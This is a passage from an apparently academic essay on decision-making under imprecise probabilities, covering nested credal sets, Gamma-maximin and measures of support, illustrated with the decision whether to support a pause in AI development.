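The break-even probability is 0.44 in every row. With one fixed set of probabilities, multiplying both payoffs by the same number could never change the verdict. Here it can, and the bounds of 0.45 and 0.42 now belong to different levels of confidence instead of being rival descriptions of the same opinion. This fits how people often behave, since someone may act on a hunch when little is at stake but want firmer grounds when the stakes are high.

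The person must still decide how large the stakes have to be before moving to a wider set, so there is a threshold in the stakes as well as in the probabilities. How the person divides up their decisions also matters. The largest decision in the table is equivalent to 10,000 of the smallest, all depending on the same event. Taken one at a time, each small decision would require supporting the pause, but the whole package is incomparable with doing nothing. The commenter who defended maximality raised a more basic doubt, that theories of this kind rely on structure beyond the credal set without justification. Rinard's question about fuzzy sets also applies, because the outermost set needs an edge unless it contains every probability function. If it does contain every function, almost everything would be incomparable at the highest stakes.

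Jansen and colleagues describe a simple way statisticians generate nested sets. Each set contains every mixture of a starting probability function with another probability function, where the other function has a weight of ε. A larger ε produces a larger set. If the starting function gives the pause a probability of 0.55, the bounds on that probability are 0.55(1 − ε) and 0.55(1 − ε) + ε.

| ε | Bounds on p | Gain 56, loss 44 |
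|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.495 to 0.595 | Support preferred |
| 0.2 | 0.44 to 0.64 | Tie at the lower bound |
| 0.3 | 0.385 to 0.685 | Incomparable |

The person still prefers supporting a pause to doing nothing as long as their distrust of the starting probability is below 0.2. Reporting this threshold may be more useful than reporting a verdict, because readers who would set different bounds can compare it with their own distrust.

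Applying Gamma-maximin to such a set is equivalent to using Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 criterion, which takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility and its worst possible result. At ε = 0.2, supporting a pause scores 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−44) = 0, the same as doing nothing. Jansen and colleagues also note that Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model has this form, with the observed frequency as the starting probability. In that model ε equals s/(n + s), so it shrinks as the number of observations n grows. After 11 successes in 20 trials with s = 5, for example, ε is 0.2 and the bounds are 0.44 and 0.64. There is no comparable record of pauses in AI development, so the person would have to choose ε by judgement.

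### Measuring support within the set

Another approach keeps the set fixed and measures how much of it supports an act. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures for E-admissible acts, both based on the region of the credal set in which the act is best. The first is the region's diameter, the largest distance between two functions in it. The second is the size of the largest cube of a particular kind that fits inside. A long, thin region has a large diameter but fits only a small cube, so an act can do well on the first measure even if a slight change to the probabilities in some direction would stop it being best. Both measures can be computed by linear programming.

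With one event, the region is an interval, so length can measure the support for each act. At equal stakes and bounds of 0.45 and 0.65, supporting a pause is best over a length of 0.15, or three quarters of the interval, and opposing it is best over a length of 0.05, or one quarter. Maximality permits doing nothing, but doing nothing is best only at p = 0.5, where all three acts tie, so its support has zero length. The difference between the first two shares is 0.5, the same as the degree on Vinding's index.

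The two approaches agree here because expected utility changes at a constant rate along the interval. They disagree when there are more states. Vinding's index depends only on the highest and lowest expectations, so it can't distinguish one mildly dissenting extreme point from a large region of dissent that produces the same range. Vinding recognizes this and suggests giving the credal set extra structure, such as nested regions of plausibility. Measures of size make this distinction, but they don't account for how much is at stake in each region. They also treat equal lengths as equally important, but the evidence about a pause gives the person no reason to think that the stretch from 0.45 to 0.50 matters exactly a third as much as the one from 0.50 to 0.65.
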